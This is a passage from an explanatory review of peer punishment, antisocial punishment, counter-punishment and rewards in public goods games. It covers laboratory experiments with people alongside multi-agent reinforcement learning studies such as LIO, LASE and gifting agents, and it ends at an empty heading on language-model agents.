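Gürdal, Torul and Yahşi (2023), in *The Seeds of Success*, suspected that the order of the games had made punishment look less effective than it is. Before the original Istanbul students played with punishment, they had played ten rounds without it, and contributions had collapsed by the end of those rounds. Gürdal and colleagues repeated the experiment at the same university, but had 60 students play only with punishment and another 60 only without. This time contributions averaged 10.9 tokens with punishment and 6.1 without.

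Groups' contributions tended to stay near their starting level. In the original Istanbul data, a group that contributed one token more than another in its first round with punishment also contributed about one token more in its last. The same was true in six cities that Gürdal and colleagues considered similar to Istanbul, including Athens and Muscat. In the original experiment, 7 of Istanbul's 16 groups began the punishment game by contributing less than a quarter of their tokens, compared with 2 of 15 groups in the new experiment.

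The team then simulated the new groups, starting each simulated player with a real participant's first contribution. The players then followed simple rules fitted to the data, mostly moving towards their group's average. These rules were enough to reproduce the path of most groups. Under them, a fine can either raise or lower contributions. When below-average contributors raise their contribution, they add about 0.4 extra tokens for each deduction point they have just received. When players at or above the average lower theirs, they cut about 0.5 tokens more for each point.

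So some of the lasting difference between cities may come from what players expected of one another at the start. But antisocial punishment may still matter. In Herrmann's data, players in the cities with the lowest first-round contributions also spent the most on antisocial punishment later, so the effects of initial expectations and antisocial punishment are hard to separate. The new Istanbul groups still contributed much less than the groups in Boston, and they earned less with punishment (19.4 tokens per round) than without it (23.6).

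### Hitting back

Players in these experiments never learned who had fined them. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), players did learn this, and a third stage let them fine their punishers in return. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that couldn't punish.

*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) describes an earlier version in more detail. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in groups that stayed together.

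| | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Punishment and counter-punishment | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Punishment only | 14.8 | 12.5 |

The samples are small, with six groups for the first two rows and three for the last. Players retaliated after 30% of fines, and in about two-fifths of those cases they assigned more points than they had received. Fines also became less effective, with only 30% of the people fined contributing more in the next round, compared with 89% in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. One participant assigned 77 points to the other members of his group, failed to change their behaviour and eventually cut his own contribution.

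The risk of retaliation and the low chance of reform make the reluctance to punish easy to understand. In the pot game, a contributor pays 5 tokens to assign five points to a free-rider. If the free-rider retaliates with five points one time in four, the contributor loses another 3.75 tokens on average, for a total of 8.75. A free-rider who reformed for good would bring the contributor 8 tokens per round, but if only three in ten reform, the average gain is 2.4 tokens per round, and the contributor needs four rounds to recover the cost.

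Nikiforakis gave players new numbers each round so that nobody could carry a grudge into the next one, but outside the laboratory people usually know who did what. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) reviews several experiments on this. When players kept the same numbers and could go on punishing for as many stages as they liked, long feuds were rare. People avoided them largely by not punishing free-riders in the first place, and contributions declined. In another experiment, the threat of retaliation made third parties much less willing to punish someone who had taken money from another player.

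Retaliation may affect whether punishment raises earnings in the long run. Gächter, Renner and Sefton found that punishment raised earnings over 50 rounds of a game in which players could not respond directly to being punished. Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran a 30-round game with few limits on whom players could punish and when and, according to Andrighetto and colleagues, found no evidence that punishment raised earnings. The games differ in length, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but the benefit seems to depend partly on rules that protect the punisher.

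### Water users in Namibia

Most of this evidence comes from students, but *How does income inequality affect cooperation and punishment in public good settings?* (Prediger, 2011) recruited 120 people from 11 villages in southern Namibia, where local associations collect fees to maintain the water supply. Some users refuse to pay, and the associations have no legal way to make them. If peer punishment worked in the experiment, it might give these associations another way to enforce payment.

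Punishment did not raise contributions in an experiment where groups of four played six rounds without it and then six with it. In half of the groups everyone received 30 tokens per round, and in the other half two people received 20 and two received 40. The equal groups contributed 47% of their tokens without punishment and 44% with it, while the unequal groups contributed 56% and 55%. People still used about three in ten of their chances to punish, so average earnings over six rounds fell from 271 tokens to 214.

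In 55% of cases the target had contributed at least as large a share of their tokens as the punisher. These cases don't seem to explain the failure, because Prediger found that fines changed hardly anyone's contributions. After being fined, high contributors didn't contribute less and low contributors didn't contribute more. But fines led to more fines. Other things being equal, each point that a group assigned in one round came with about 0.7 more points in the next.

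The participants in Namibia usually knew the others in their group, and a neighbour's fine may feel different from a stranger's. They also didn't know whether a fine came from someone who had given more or someone who had given less, so they could learn little from it about what to change. Every group played without punishment first. That order seems to have held back contributions in Istanbul, but it probably matters less in Namibia, where contributions hadn't collapsed before punishment began.

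### Why punish someone who benefits the group?

A player who puts all 20 tokens in the pot gives 8 tokens to each of the other three players. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* points out that people who punish such generosity also benefit from it. Herrmann and colleagues suggest several motives, and the evidence is strongest for revenge.

The researchers measured revenge by testing whether people who received more fines in one round imposed more antisocial fines in the next. They did across the 16 cities as a whole, but the effect was clear in only seven of them individually. Players couldn't identify who had punished them, but could reasonably suspect the high contributors, who had the most reason to fine others. Revenge can't be the whole explanation, since the Namibian participants imposed antisocial fines in the first round with punishment,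 when they had nothing to avenge.

Another possible motive is rivalry for relative standing. A deduction point costs the target three times as much as the punisher, so it improves the punisher's position relative to that person. The envy that Hughes and colleagues built into their agents wouldn't lead a free-rider to punish contributors, because a free-rider with 44 tokens is already ahead of contributors with 24. The free-rider would have to enjoy increasing its lead. Even then, if it assigns one point to a contributor, its lead over that person rises from 20 tokens to 22, but its lead over each of the other two falls to 19. Its combined lead stays at 60 tokens, and it has spent one. Rivalry is therefore a better explanation if people care about beating someone in particular. Taggers in the commons game competed for apples, so each hit left more for them to collect.

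Dasgupta and Musolesi cite an experiment by Pleasant and Barclay (2018) in which people punished high cooperators more when competing to be chosen as partners. A very generous person makes others look worse, so punishing that person may improve one's own chances of being chosen.

Low contributors may resent generous people for making them look bad, even when there is nothing to compete for. Psychologists call this "do-gooder derogation". If this were the main motive, the most generous players should receive the most antisocial punishment, but in most cities players received less of it the more they contributed. This fits better with another motive, that some people fine others who gave as much as they did, hoping to get them to give even more.

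### When every strategy can punish

Many theoretical models leave out antisocial punishment by allowing only contributors to punish and only free-riders to be punished. In the optional project of Hauert, Sigmund and colleagues, for example, players cycle among contributing, free-riding and staying out, and contributors who fine free-riders keep them from taking over.

Rand and Nowak (2011) extended this kind of model so that every strategy could punish every other, which lets free-riders and non-participants also protect their positions by punishing. For example, if two contributors meet three non-participants in the version described earlier, the contributors earn 2 each and the non-participants earn 1 each, so contributing spreads. If each non-participant also pays 0.3 per contributor to fine them 1, the contributors end up with −1 each and the non-participants with 0.4 each, so contributing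 no longer spreads. Non-participants pay nothing most of the time, because they have nobody to fine until contributors appear.

Free-riders can likewise fine people who stay out, which keeps non-participants from taking over. Punishment then helps preserve whichever strategy is already common, and most of its advantage for cooperation disappears. Boyd and Richerson similarly found that punishment can stabilise any behaviour, but their punishers enforce a rule of the whole group, while punishers here can simply be defending themselves against competitors.

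Antisocial punishers need not always win, because non-participants who leave the fining to others save the 0.3 fee. These non-participants are second-order free-riders, like contributors who don't punish. Still, Engelmann and Nikiforakis count Rand and Nowak's model among several that suggest peer punishment is less likely to raise group earnings, even in the long run, when so many forms of it are possible.

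### Five learners with a reputation to protect

Dasgupta and Musolesi studied what happens when learning agents can punish cooperators as well as defectors. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma over 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each, and the researchers repeated every experiment 20 times. Each agent had up to three neural networks, one for choosing a partner, one for playing the game and one for deciding whether to punish.

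At the start of an episode, each agent either received a random partner or chose one by reputation. The chosen agent couldn't refuse, so popular agents played more games. With direct punishment, each partner decided after every round whether to punish the other. With third-party punishment, two uninvolved agents, drawn at random, made that decision instead, one for each partner. Some groups used both kinds, which doubled the opportunities to punish.

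An agent's reputation rose by 1 when it cooperated and fell by 1 when it defected. It rose by 2 when the agent punished a defector ("just" punishment) and fell by 3 when it punished a cooperator ("unjust" punishment). Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target, a far greater loss for the punisher than in the laboratory games. The researchers compared two ways of compensating agents for punishing defectors.

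| Action | Punisher | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish a cooperator, either scheme | −10 | −3 | −13 |
| Punish a defector, Scheme 1 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Punish a defector, Scheme 2 | +2 | −3 | −1 |

Scheme 1 tested whether a good reputation is enough to motivate costly punishment. Agents stopped punishing and ended up defecting in every group, including those where they chose partners by reputation. This is evidence that reputation does not solve second-order free-riding, at least for learners like these. One likely reason is that punishing reduces an agent's reward immediately, while a better reputation can bring it more games only in later episodes. Those extra games are also worth little when everyone is defecting.

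Under Scheme 2, where just punishment was profitable, all groups learned to cooperate. But different kinds of punishment led to different results.

| | Direct | Third-party | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early punishment | Often unjust | More often just | Just within 100 episodes |
| Punishment once behaviour settled | Always just | Some still unjust | Some still unjust |
| Final cooperation | Lowest, with about a tenth still defecting | Higher | Highest |
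| Final total reward | Highest | Intermediate | Lowest |

At first, agents using direct punishment punished more than the other groups, and a smaller share of their punishment was just, which gave them little reason to cooperate. But because so many agents were defecting, they had many chances to learn that punishing a defector is profitable. Just punishment started to rise after about episode 140, and by about episode 265 the agents punished only defectors. Cooperation rose quickly from about episode 350. As defectors became rarer, so did punishment, and the few remaining defectors were under little pressure to change.

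With third-party punishment, a larger share of early punishment fell on defectors, so cooperation spread sooner. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that it may have spread too soon for some agents to learn whom to punish. With few defectors left to learn from, these agents went on punishing cooperators. The extra punishment kept up the pressure to cooperate but used up much of the reward from cooperation.

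One unjust punishment lowers the group's total reward as much as 13 just ones, so a population can cooperate more and still earn less. Groups with both kinds of punishment had twice as many chances to punish unjustly, and they had the lowest total reward throughout. If each punishment had reduced reward less, groups with third-party punishment might well have earned more than the others.

The groups also differed in what their agents could see while playing. Agents in third-party groups could see their own and their partner's reputation, but agents using only direct punishment saw just the previous moves. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each group the information that worked best for it, which makes the contest fair but makes it harder to tell whether the kind of punishment caused the difference in results. In third-party groups with partner choice, seeing reputations during play slowed learning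 and raised final cooperation, so it may account for some of their lead.

The claim that direct punishers never punished unjustly also seems inconsistent with the stated settings, which have the punishing network choose at random at least 20% of the time, even late in training. About half of those random choices would be to punish, so an agent would punish about one cooperator in ten. Presumably, either the reported share of just punishment leaves out these random choices or the actual settings differed from those stated.

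### What partner choice adds

When agents could choose partners, they learned to pick cooperators nearly every time. In groups with direct punishment, they also came to favour agents who punished justly, though no group came to favour punishers in general. Partner choice increased cooperation somewhat in the direct-punishment groups. It also seemed to smooth out cycles in which free-riding rose, punishment followed and free-riding fell again. In groups with third-party punishment, partner choice slightly delayed cooperation, perhaps because the agents had more to learn.

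Groups drifted into defection when agents could use reputations to decide whom to punish, whether punishment was direct or third-party. A plausible reason is that an agent with a bad record can then be fined even after cooperating, which gives it little incentive to improve. Cooperation also failed when agents knew one another's reputations and past moves but could neither punish nor choose partners.

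The results were similar in groups of up to 30 agents, although larger groups with third-party punishment and partner choice cooperated slightly more.

### Which remedies work?

This study offers only limited support for reputational loss, the most obvious remedy for antisocial punishment. Unjust punishment lowered an agent's reputation by 3 and its reward by 10, but third-party groups still didn't eliminate it. In groups that did, the loss of reward alone may have been enough. An experiment in which unjust punishment affected only reputation would better test the effect of reputation.

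Dasgupta and Musolesi also assume that every agent knows every other agent's true reputation, as if gossip were complete and honest. All their results with partner choice depend on this assumption. So do all their results with third-party punishment, because those agents saw reputations while playing even when they couldn't choose partners. Only the groups with direct punishment and random partners cooperated without using reputation, and they still relied on the designer's reward for punishing defectors. Scheme 1 failed even with perfectly honest reputations, and false gossip would hardly have helped it.

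An accurate record can also be misleading. Two agents that defect against and punish each other every round each lose 1 for defecting and gain 2 for just punishment, so their reputations rise by 1 per round, as fast as the reputation of an agent that always cooperates and never punishes. Past behaviour also never fades from the score, so an agent that has cooperated for a thousand rounds could defect for hundreds before its reputation looked poor. In an earlier study by Anastassacos and colleagues, by contrast, reputations reflected only the latest move, so an agent could cooperate just before others chose their partners and then exploit whoever picked it.

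Another approach is to have agents commit to how they will behave before they play. Both sides then know what counts as an offence, so a fine for breaking the agreement is easier to distinguish from an attack. Dasgupta and Musolesi cite models by Han and colleagues in which prior commitments restrain antisocial punishment and work better with punishment than without it.

Communication can serve a similar purpose for people. Andrighetto and colleagues let 48 groups of four punish and counter-punish over ten rounds. Players kept the same identifying numbers throughout, so they could keep track of one another. Some could attach a message to a fine, stating how much one should contribute and why. Others had to write to anyone they counter-punished. Either kind of message raised contributions and earnings, and allowing both kinds raised them no further. The groups without messages didn't seem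 to cooperate less than groups in earlier experiments that had no counter-punishment, so retaliation may do less damage when people can recognise one another. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of messages, because it comes from comparing separate experiments.

One could also limit who may punish whom. Hiding the punisher's identity prevents targeted revenge, but the fined players in Herrmann's and Prediger's experiments punished others instead. Adding another round of punishment doesn't clearly help either. In an experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues (2006), the extra round reduced the punishment of high contributors but led to other harmful punishment, and groups were no better off.

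In software, a designer can make it impossible to fine a cooperator, as 't Hoen and colleagues did in their ring. This works if the environment can tell who cooperated, which is easy in a prisoner's dilemma but much harder in a game like Clean Up, where no single move counts as cooperation. It also leaves the designer, not the agents, to decide what counts as an offence. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the damage from antisocial punishment helps explain why modern societies discourage revenge and leave punishment to the state. Antisocial punishment was lowest where the rule of law was strong, so they think peer punishment may work best as a complement to effective courts and police.

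## Punishment compared with giving rewards

Agents can also reward one another for cooperating instead of fining free-riders. In theory, a fine and a reward of the same size change the incentive to cooperate equally. In the four-player pot game, a lone free-rider earns 44 tokens and would earn 32 by contributing. A fine of 15 for keeping the tokens lowers the 44 to 29, and a reward of 15 for contributing raises the 32 to 47. Either way, contributing earns 3 tokens more than keeping.

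Punishment and reward begin to differ when an agent has to discover them by trial and error. The simple learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each payoff needs either sixteen fines or sixteen rewards before contributing looks better than free-riding. Others can fine it every time it free-rides, but it receives a reward only when it happens to contribute. If it tries contributing in one round out of twenty, sixteen rewards take about 320 rounds.

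### What each tool costs as cooperation spreads

Suppose a group has ten members, and rewarding a cooperator or fining a defector costs 1 each time. The table shows the total cost per round of rewarding every cooperator or fining every defector.

| Cooperators among the ten | Cost of rewarding them | Cost of punishing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

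Rewards therefore take fewer resources than punishment when a group is starting to cooperate, but more when it is maintaining cooperation. A threat that everybody heeds uses no resources, while rewards have to continue for as long as the cooperation does. A group might do best to begin with rewards and switch to fines later. Something similar happens in the model of Sasaki and colleagues, where a fund that rewards cooperators gets a punishment fund started.

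In the pot game, a contributor can gain more by fining a free-rider than by rewarding it, because the fines can stop once the free-rider reforms. The contributor spends 5 tokens a round on fines until then, and afterwards gains 8 tokens a round. If a reward has the same price (1 token spent gives the recipient 3), the contributor has to keep spending 5 and gains only 3. A plain transfer, in which the recipient gets exactly what the giver pays, isn't worth making, because the free-rider needs more than 12 tokens to change its behaviour and the giver gains only 8 from the change. Three contributors could share the payment at a little over 4 tokens each, but each would do better if the other two paid, so rewards also have second-order free-riders.

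A transfer moves tokens from one member to another and leaves the group's total unchanged, while a fine destroys both what the punisher pays and what the target loses. A fine may therefore cost the group more than a transfer, even when it costs the punisher less.

### Rewarders and punishers in one population

Most evolutionary models include either rewarders or punishers, but not both. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) puts both into one population with plain cooperators and defectors. Agents meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner earns nothing. Punishers and rewarders both cooperate in this game. Afterwards, a punisher gives up ε of its payoff to reduce a defecting partner's payoff by δ, and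 a rewarder gives up ε to increase a cooperating partner's payoff by δ.

Let y be the share of defectors, z the share of punishers and w the share of rewarders. If agents meet at random, a defector earns

2 − y − δz − δw

more than a plain cooperator. Punishers and rewarders reduce this advantage equally, as the symmetry suggests. But a punisher earns εy less than a plain cooperator, and a rewarder earns ε(1 − y) less. The punisher's burden disappears as defectors do, just when the rewarder's burden is greatest.

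The same equations show that rewards aren't always better than punishment at starting cooperation. In a population of defectors and punishers, punishers spread once their share exceeds (1 + ε)/(δ + ε − 1). For rewarders among defectors, the threshold is 1/(δ − ε − 1). If ε is 0.6 and δ is 3, punishers need 62% of the population and rewarders need 71%. At that strength, neither strategy spreads until most agents already cooperate, and by then rewarding lowers an agent's own payoff more than punishing does. If δ is 5, the thresholds fall to 35% for punishers and 29% for rewarders. Rewarders need a smaller starting share than punishers only if rewards are strong enough to work while cooperators are still a minority.

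Nguyen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, where each agent plays its four neighbours and tends to copy those that earn more. Rewarding and fining reduced an agent's own payoff by the same amount, and a reward raised the recipient's payoff by as much as a fine lowered it. An outside institution could subsidise whichever types of agent the researchers chose. Subsidies to punishers increased cooperation more than subsidies to rewarders did, and subsidies to plain cooperators didn't help. Rewarders did more for the population's total payoff, partly because a reward that takes 0.6 from the giver and gives the recipient 3 adds 2.4 to the total, while a fine that takes 0.6 from the punisher and 3 from the target removes 3.6.

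Punishment and reward each worked well only when strong. With ε at 0.6 and δ at 1 or below, cooperation died out whichever type the institution subsidised, and defectors survived in every run. The comparison is also somewhat indirect because every simulation began with all four types. The conclusion that punishment favours cooperation and reward favours welfare therefore rests largely on which subsidies helped.

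*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) reports a similar result from another model. Peer punishment usually led to more cooperation than peer reward, but reward led to higher welfare in most cases. More frequent mutation made punishment even more wasteful, presumably because it kept producing new defectors to punish.

### Experiments with people

How people respond to rewards seems to depend a lot on what the rewards are worth. In *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007) made rewards simple transfers, so the recipient gained exactly what the giver gave up. Participants gave many rewards at first but fewer over time, and contributions fell too. Fines sustained contributions better than rewards did, and contributions were highest when participants could use both.

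Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) found more favourable results for rewards in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*. Their groups of four stayed together for 50 rounds, and players could recognise one another from round to round. A player could pay 4 units to give someone 12, or pay 4 to take 12 away. Rewards kept contributions as high as punishment did, and groups with rewards earned more. When both options were available, groups that rewarded more had higher contributions and earnings, while groups that punished more earned less, and punishment had no effect on contributions.

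But these rewards were profitable in themselves. If all four players reward one another every round, each pays 12 units and receives 36, a gain of 24. If they all contribute everything to the pot, each gains only 12. The higher earnings therefore came partly from exchanging rewards, a second and more lucrative form of cooperation. Players can also punish a partner who free-rides, at no cost to themselves, by no longer rewarding them, which saves 4 units and denies the partner 12. Players in the experiment by Sefton and colleagues could withhold rewards too, but had less reason to start giving them.

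*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011), a meta-analysis of 187 effect sizes, found that rewards and punishments both increased cooperation, with no reliable difference between them. Both worked better when they were costly to the person using them. This is good evidence that rewards can change behaviour as much as punishments do, but it doesn't settle which leaves people better off, because the meta-analysis measured cooperation and not earnings. The large experiment by Alsobay and colleagues gives mild support for rewards on earnings, since making them available raised the predicted earnings of groups that could punish.

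### Gifts between learning agents

The easiest way to let learning agents reward each other is to make giving one of their actions. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) did this in a rebuilt version of Perolat and colleagues' commons game. Each of the ten agents had the usual tagging beam and a gifting beam, which split a gift of 1 point among all the other agents within range.

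Lupu and Precup tried three rules for where the points given as gifts came from. In the zero-sum version, the giver lost the point it gave. In the fixed-budget version, each agent started every episode with 40 points that it could only give away. In the replenishable version, an agent received 1 point to give away for every two apples it collected.

Only zero-sum gifts prevented the collapse. Agents with gift budgets exhausted the apples between about episode 1,500 and episode 3,500 of training, as did agents that couldn't give. Agents with zero-sum gifts saw their harvest dip only briefly, and it peaked by about episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others' did.

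Gifts seem to have worked mainly by teaching agents to tag, rather than by rewarding them for sparing the apples. During training, agents sometimes have to take random actions, including giving. An agent loses points on a zero-sum gift only if somebody is within range, so it can avoid the loss by first tagging whoever is in front of it, which removes them. The giving and tagging beams have the same range, and these agents learned to aim before the apples became scarce. For most of the period when the other groups were short of apples, these agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts but removed more rivals.

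Lupu and Precup believe that gifts also encouraged restraint. They tested agents from different stages of training with both beams switched off. Between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, the agents trained with zero-sum gifts harvested more sustainably than the others, though they too became greedy in the end. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gifting beam rewards greedy and careful agents alike, and the agents can't tell one another apart. Agents trained with fewer active rivals may also have had less reason to strip a patch. Under all three funding schemes, the agents eventually stopped giving.

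### Why gifts disappear, and what they can do first

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) prove in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that selfish players won't give rewards to one another in a game played once. Whatever the others do, a player who gives away g points would earn g more by making the same move without the gift. No pure-strategy equilibrium can therefore include a gift, and allowing gifts leaves the game's pure-strategy equilibria unchanged. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the only equilibrium is still mutual defection.

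Gifts can still matter in a game with two equilibria, because they can change which one the learners reach. Wang and colleagues studied a stag hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt or forage. Two hunters earn 2 points each, and a forager always earns 1. A lone hunter loses 2, 6 or 10 points, depending on the version. Hunting together is best for both, but when the loss is 6, hunting is better than foraging only if the partner hunts more than 7/8 of the time. Learners that start unsure of each other therefore tend to settle on foraging.

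The researchers treated learning as a path through the space of possible policies and mapped the basin of attraction of the hunting equilibrium, which is the set of starting points from which two learners end up hunting. Adding gifts of 10 points enlarged this basin. The researchers then trained 1,024 pairs or groups of Q-learners from random starting points in each version of the game.

| Version of the stag hunt | Reach joint hunting without gifts | With gifts |
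|---|---|---|
| Lone hunter loses 10 | 0% | 19.0% |
| Lone hunter loses 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Lone hunter loses 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Lone hunter loses 6, four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |

Gifts helped most when hunting was riskiest and hurt slightly when it was safest. Even with gifts, about four in five pairs never learned to hunt together.

Wang and colleagues say that a gift reduces the recipient's risk. That can't be the whole explanation for a game played once. Both players move at the same time and the gift arrives whether the recipient hunts or forages, so it doesn't change which choice earns more. A likelier explanation is that the gifts disturb learning, because giving away 10 points lowers the giver's score so much that every action without a gift looks good in comparison. A learner that often hunts without giving may then hunt even more, although foraging would earn it slightly more.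 If both learners do this, they may pass the seven-in-eight mark before the effect wears off.

### Learning to Incentivize Others

An agent that pays for cooperation faces the same delay as one that punishes, because the benefit comes only after the recipient has learned from the payment, often many episodes later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, address this with a method called Learning to Incentivize Others, or LIO. Each agent has its usual policy and a separate neural network that sets payments. This network takes in what the agent sees and what the others are doing, and outputs a payment for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

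1. The agents play an episode, and each receives its reward from the game plus the payments from the others.
2. Each agent updates its policy in the direction that raises this total.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent works out how its own reward from the game in the second episode depends on the payments it made in the first, and adjusts its payment network.

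The fourth step uses the chain rule. If η stands for the settings of agent i's payment network, θⱼ for agent j's updated policy and Jᵢ for agent i's reward from the game, the network changes in the direction of

Σⱼ (effect of η on θⱼ) × (effect of θⱼ on Jᵢ).

The first factor is how the payment changed what the recipient learned, and the second is how much that change was worth to the payer. A term for the cost of the payments is then subtracted. 't Hoen and colleagues' foresighted learners had to guess the effect of a fine from recent trends. An LIO agent calculates the effect of a payment from the recipient's learning rule, which it must know or estimate.

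A prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. Two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while its partner gets −3. Defecting always gains an agent 1 point, so the recipient's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to

(payment for cooperating) − (payment for defecting) − 1.

A fine for defecting would have the same effect as an equal reward for cooperating, although LIO's networks can only give positive rewards. The recipient's cooperation is worth 2 points to the giver, whatever the giver does. The giver therefore raises its reward for cooperation and lowers its reward for defection until the recipient scores higher by cooperating than by defecting. Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation.

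The proof leaves out the points an agent loses by giving a reward. If they were counted, giving the reward could still be worthwhile, since the agent would give up a little over 1 point for cooperation worth 2. But it would then have a reason to stop giving rewards once the recipient cooperated out of habit.

Yang and colleagues also invented a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever, and the agent that pulls it loses 1 point. Ordinary learners ended with negative rewards. Learners with an extra action for giving rewards sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely from run to run. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9, and groups of three came close to 8.

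In a small version of the river-cleaning game, one LIO agent learned to clean while the other collected nearly all the apples and gave it rewards. Together they collected almost as much as a pair trained centrally to maximise their joint reward. At several points in training, the researchers paired the apple collector with programmed partners. Early on, it gave larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later it also rewarded misses, probably because its real partner had stopped missing, so it no longer needed to tell the two apart.

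### Who pays for the reward?

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) complain that methods which add rewards to promote cooperation often don't explain where the extra reward comes from. This is a fair criticism of LIO, which deducts the rewards an agent gives only when training the network that chooses them, and multiplies the deduction by a weight set by the designer. In the river-cleaning game the weight was 0.0001, so an agent that gave 2 points had only 0.0002 deducted. In effect, the designer supplies the rewards. Yang and colleagues explain that a high weight drives the rewards to zero before any agent can learn what they achieve.

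Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, take each gift out of the giver's own reward. Their method, LASE, estimates how much better off an agent is because of what another agent just did. It compares the agent's expected return with the average over everything the other agent might have done, weighted by how likely each action seemed. The share of reward it gives away is

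(expected return − average over the other's possible actions) ÷ ((N − 1) × (best case − worst case)),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose there are two agents, and one expects 10 points if the other cleans the river and 4 if it doesn't. If it thought cleaning had a 50% chance, the average is 7, and it gives a cleaner (10 − 7)/6, or half of its reward. If it had been 90% sure, it gives only a tenth. The formula rewards pleasant surprises, so a partner that becomes reliably helpful should receive less and less.

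In practice, LASE agents in the river-cleaning game were still giving away about 35% of their rewards by the end of training. One of the four agents did all the cleaning and collected no apples, but received the most gifts. Rewards after gifting were much more equal than in a group trained to maximise its total reward (0.80 compared with 0.50 on the equality measure of Perolat and colleagues). LASE also earned more for the group than LIO in all four grid games that Kong and colleagues tested.

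Willis and colleagues propose that agents agree, before a game starts, to share fixed proportions of their earnings. In the four-player pot game, suppose everyone keeps a share s of their earnings and divides the rest equally among the other three. Contributing one token then changes a player's final earnings by −0.6s + 0.4(1 − s), or 0.4 − s, which is a gain when everyone keeps less than 40%. The agreement has to be enforced, but no one needs to track who contributed or decide whom to reward.

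| Source of the reward | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| Zero-sum gifts (Lupu and Precup; Wang and colleagues) | The giver, in full |
| Gift budgets (Lupu and Precup) | The designer |
| LIO (Yang and colleagues) | Mostly the designer in the river-cleaning game |
| LASE (Kong and colleagues) | The giver, as a share of its reward |
| Agreed sharing (Willis and colleagues) | All parties, under a binding agreement |

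A fine that goes to the punisher, as in the games of Schmid and colleagues, also leaves the group's total payoff unchanged. Ordinary fines reduce that total, and they can provoke revenge or fall on cooperators.

### Exploitation through payments

A different danger of payments is that the recipient may end up worse off for accepting them. When Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate and defected itself. The cooperator got −3 from the game before payments, so it needed more than 1 point in payments to do better than under mutual defection, and at least 2 to do as well as under mutual cooperation.

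In *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) calls an agent exploited if its reward from the game plus the rewards other agents give it is less than it would have earned as an independent learner. To test for this, Chelărescu lowered the reward for leaving the Escape Room from 10 points to 1.1. Independent learners then stayed where they were and earned 0. With LIO, one agent learned to pull the lever in return for rewards from its partner and kept pulling it after those rewards stopped, losing 1 point each time while its partner collected the 1.1.

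Chelărescu then let agents reject payments. This ended the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents went back to earning 0. The test was hard because pulling the lever costs 1 point and opening the door is worth 1.1, so only a payment between those amounts leaves both agents better off. An agent whose payment was rejected also still lost the points, which made it harder to learn what to offer. In the original game, any payment between 1 and 10 points would benefit both agents, so rejection might be less destructive there.

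The agent giving rewards can lose too. In the river-cleaning game, Chelărescu found that the agent collecting apples ended with about −60 once the rewards it gave away were subtracted, while the cleaner ended with about +100. Two independent learners would have earned about 5 each, so the pair gained overall, but the giver would have done better without the arrangement. A likely reason for its loss is that Chelărescu kept LIO's standard settings, which penalise giving rewards so slightly that the agent had almost no reason to give less. When it did try to give less, the cleaner stopped cooperating.

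LASE partly protects the giver. In a test with three programmed partners, it gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that always went for the apples. LASE doesn't protect the recipient in the same way, and Kong and colleagues leave open what would happen if agents could refuse gifts.

Lupu and Precup warn that if gift budgets are large, agents may pursue gifts and neglect the task. Some agents similarly neglected the task when they earned a bonus for punishing.

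### No test at equal cost among learning agents

None of these studies makes learning agents give up the same amount of their own payoff to reward others as to fine them, and also counts what they give up for each. Nguyen and colleagues set the amounts equal, but their agents copy successful neighbours and don't learn from their own rewards. Lupu and Precup's agents could both tag others and give them rewards, but tagging took nothing from the tagger's payoff and worked by removing rivals.

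The closest available comparison is between two papers that use several of the same games. In the snow-clearing game, where the most a group can earn is 120, LASE came close to the maximum with gifts, and Tang and colleagues reached 119.62 with adaptive fines. In the stag-hunting game, LASE came close to 20, and the fines produced 18.96. These results suggest that either gifts or fines can solve such games. They are weak evidence of which is better, because Tang and colleagues didn't compare their method with a gifting method and left fees and fines out of the totals. That omission matters because sanctions lower a group's total, while gifts between its members cancel out. In the snow game, one full sanction removes 4.2 points, about a fifth of the 20 that the group gains from a cleared pile.

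A fair test would subtract those losses and start some groups from defection and others from cooperation. Starting every group from the same point could favour whichever tool requires agents to give up less there.

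## Costly punishment among language-model agents

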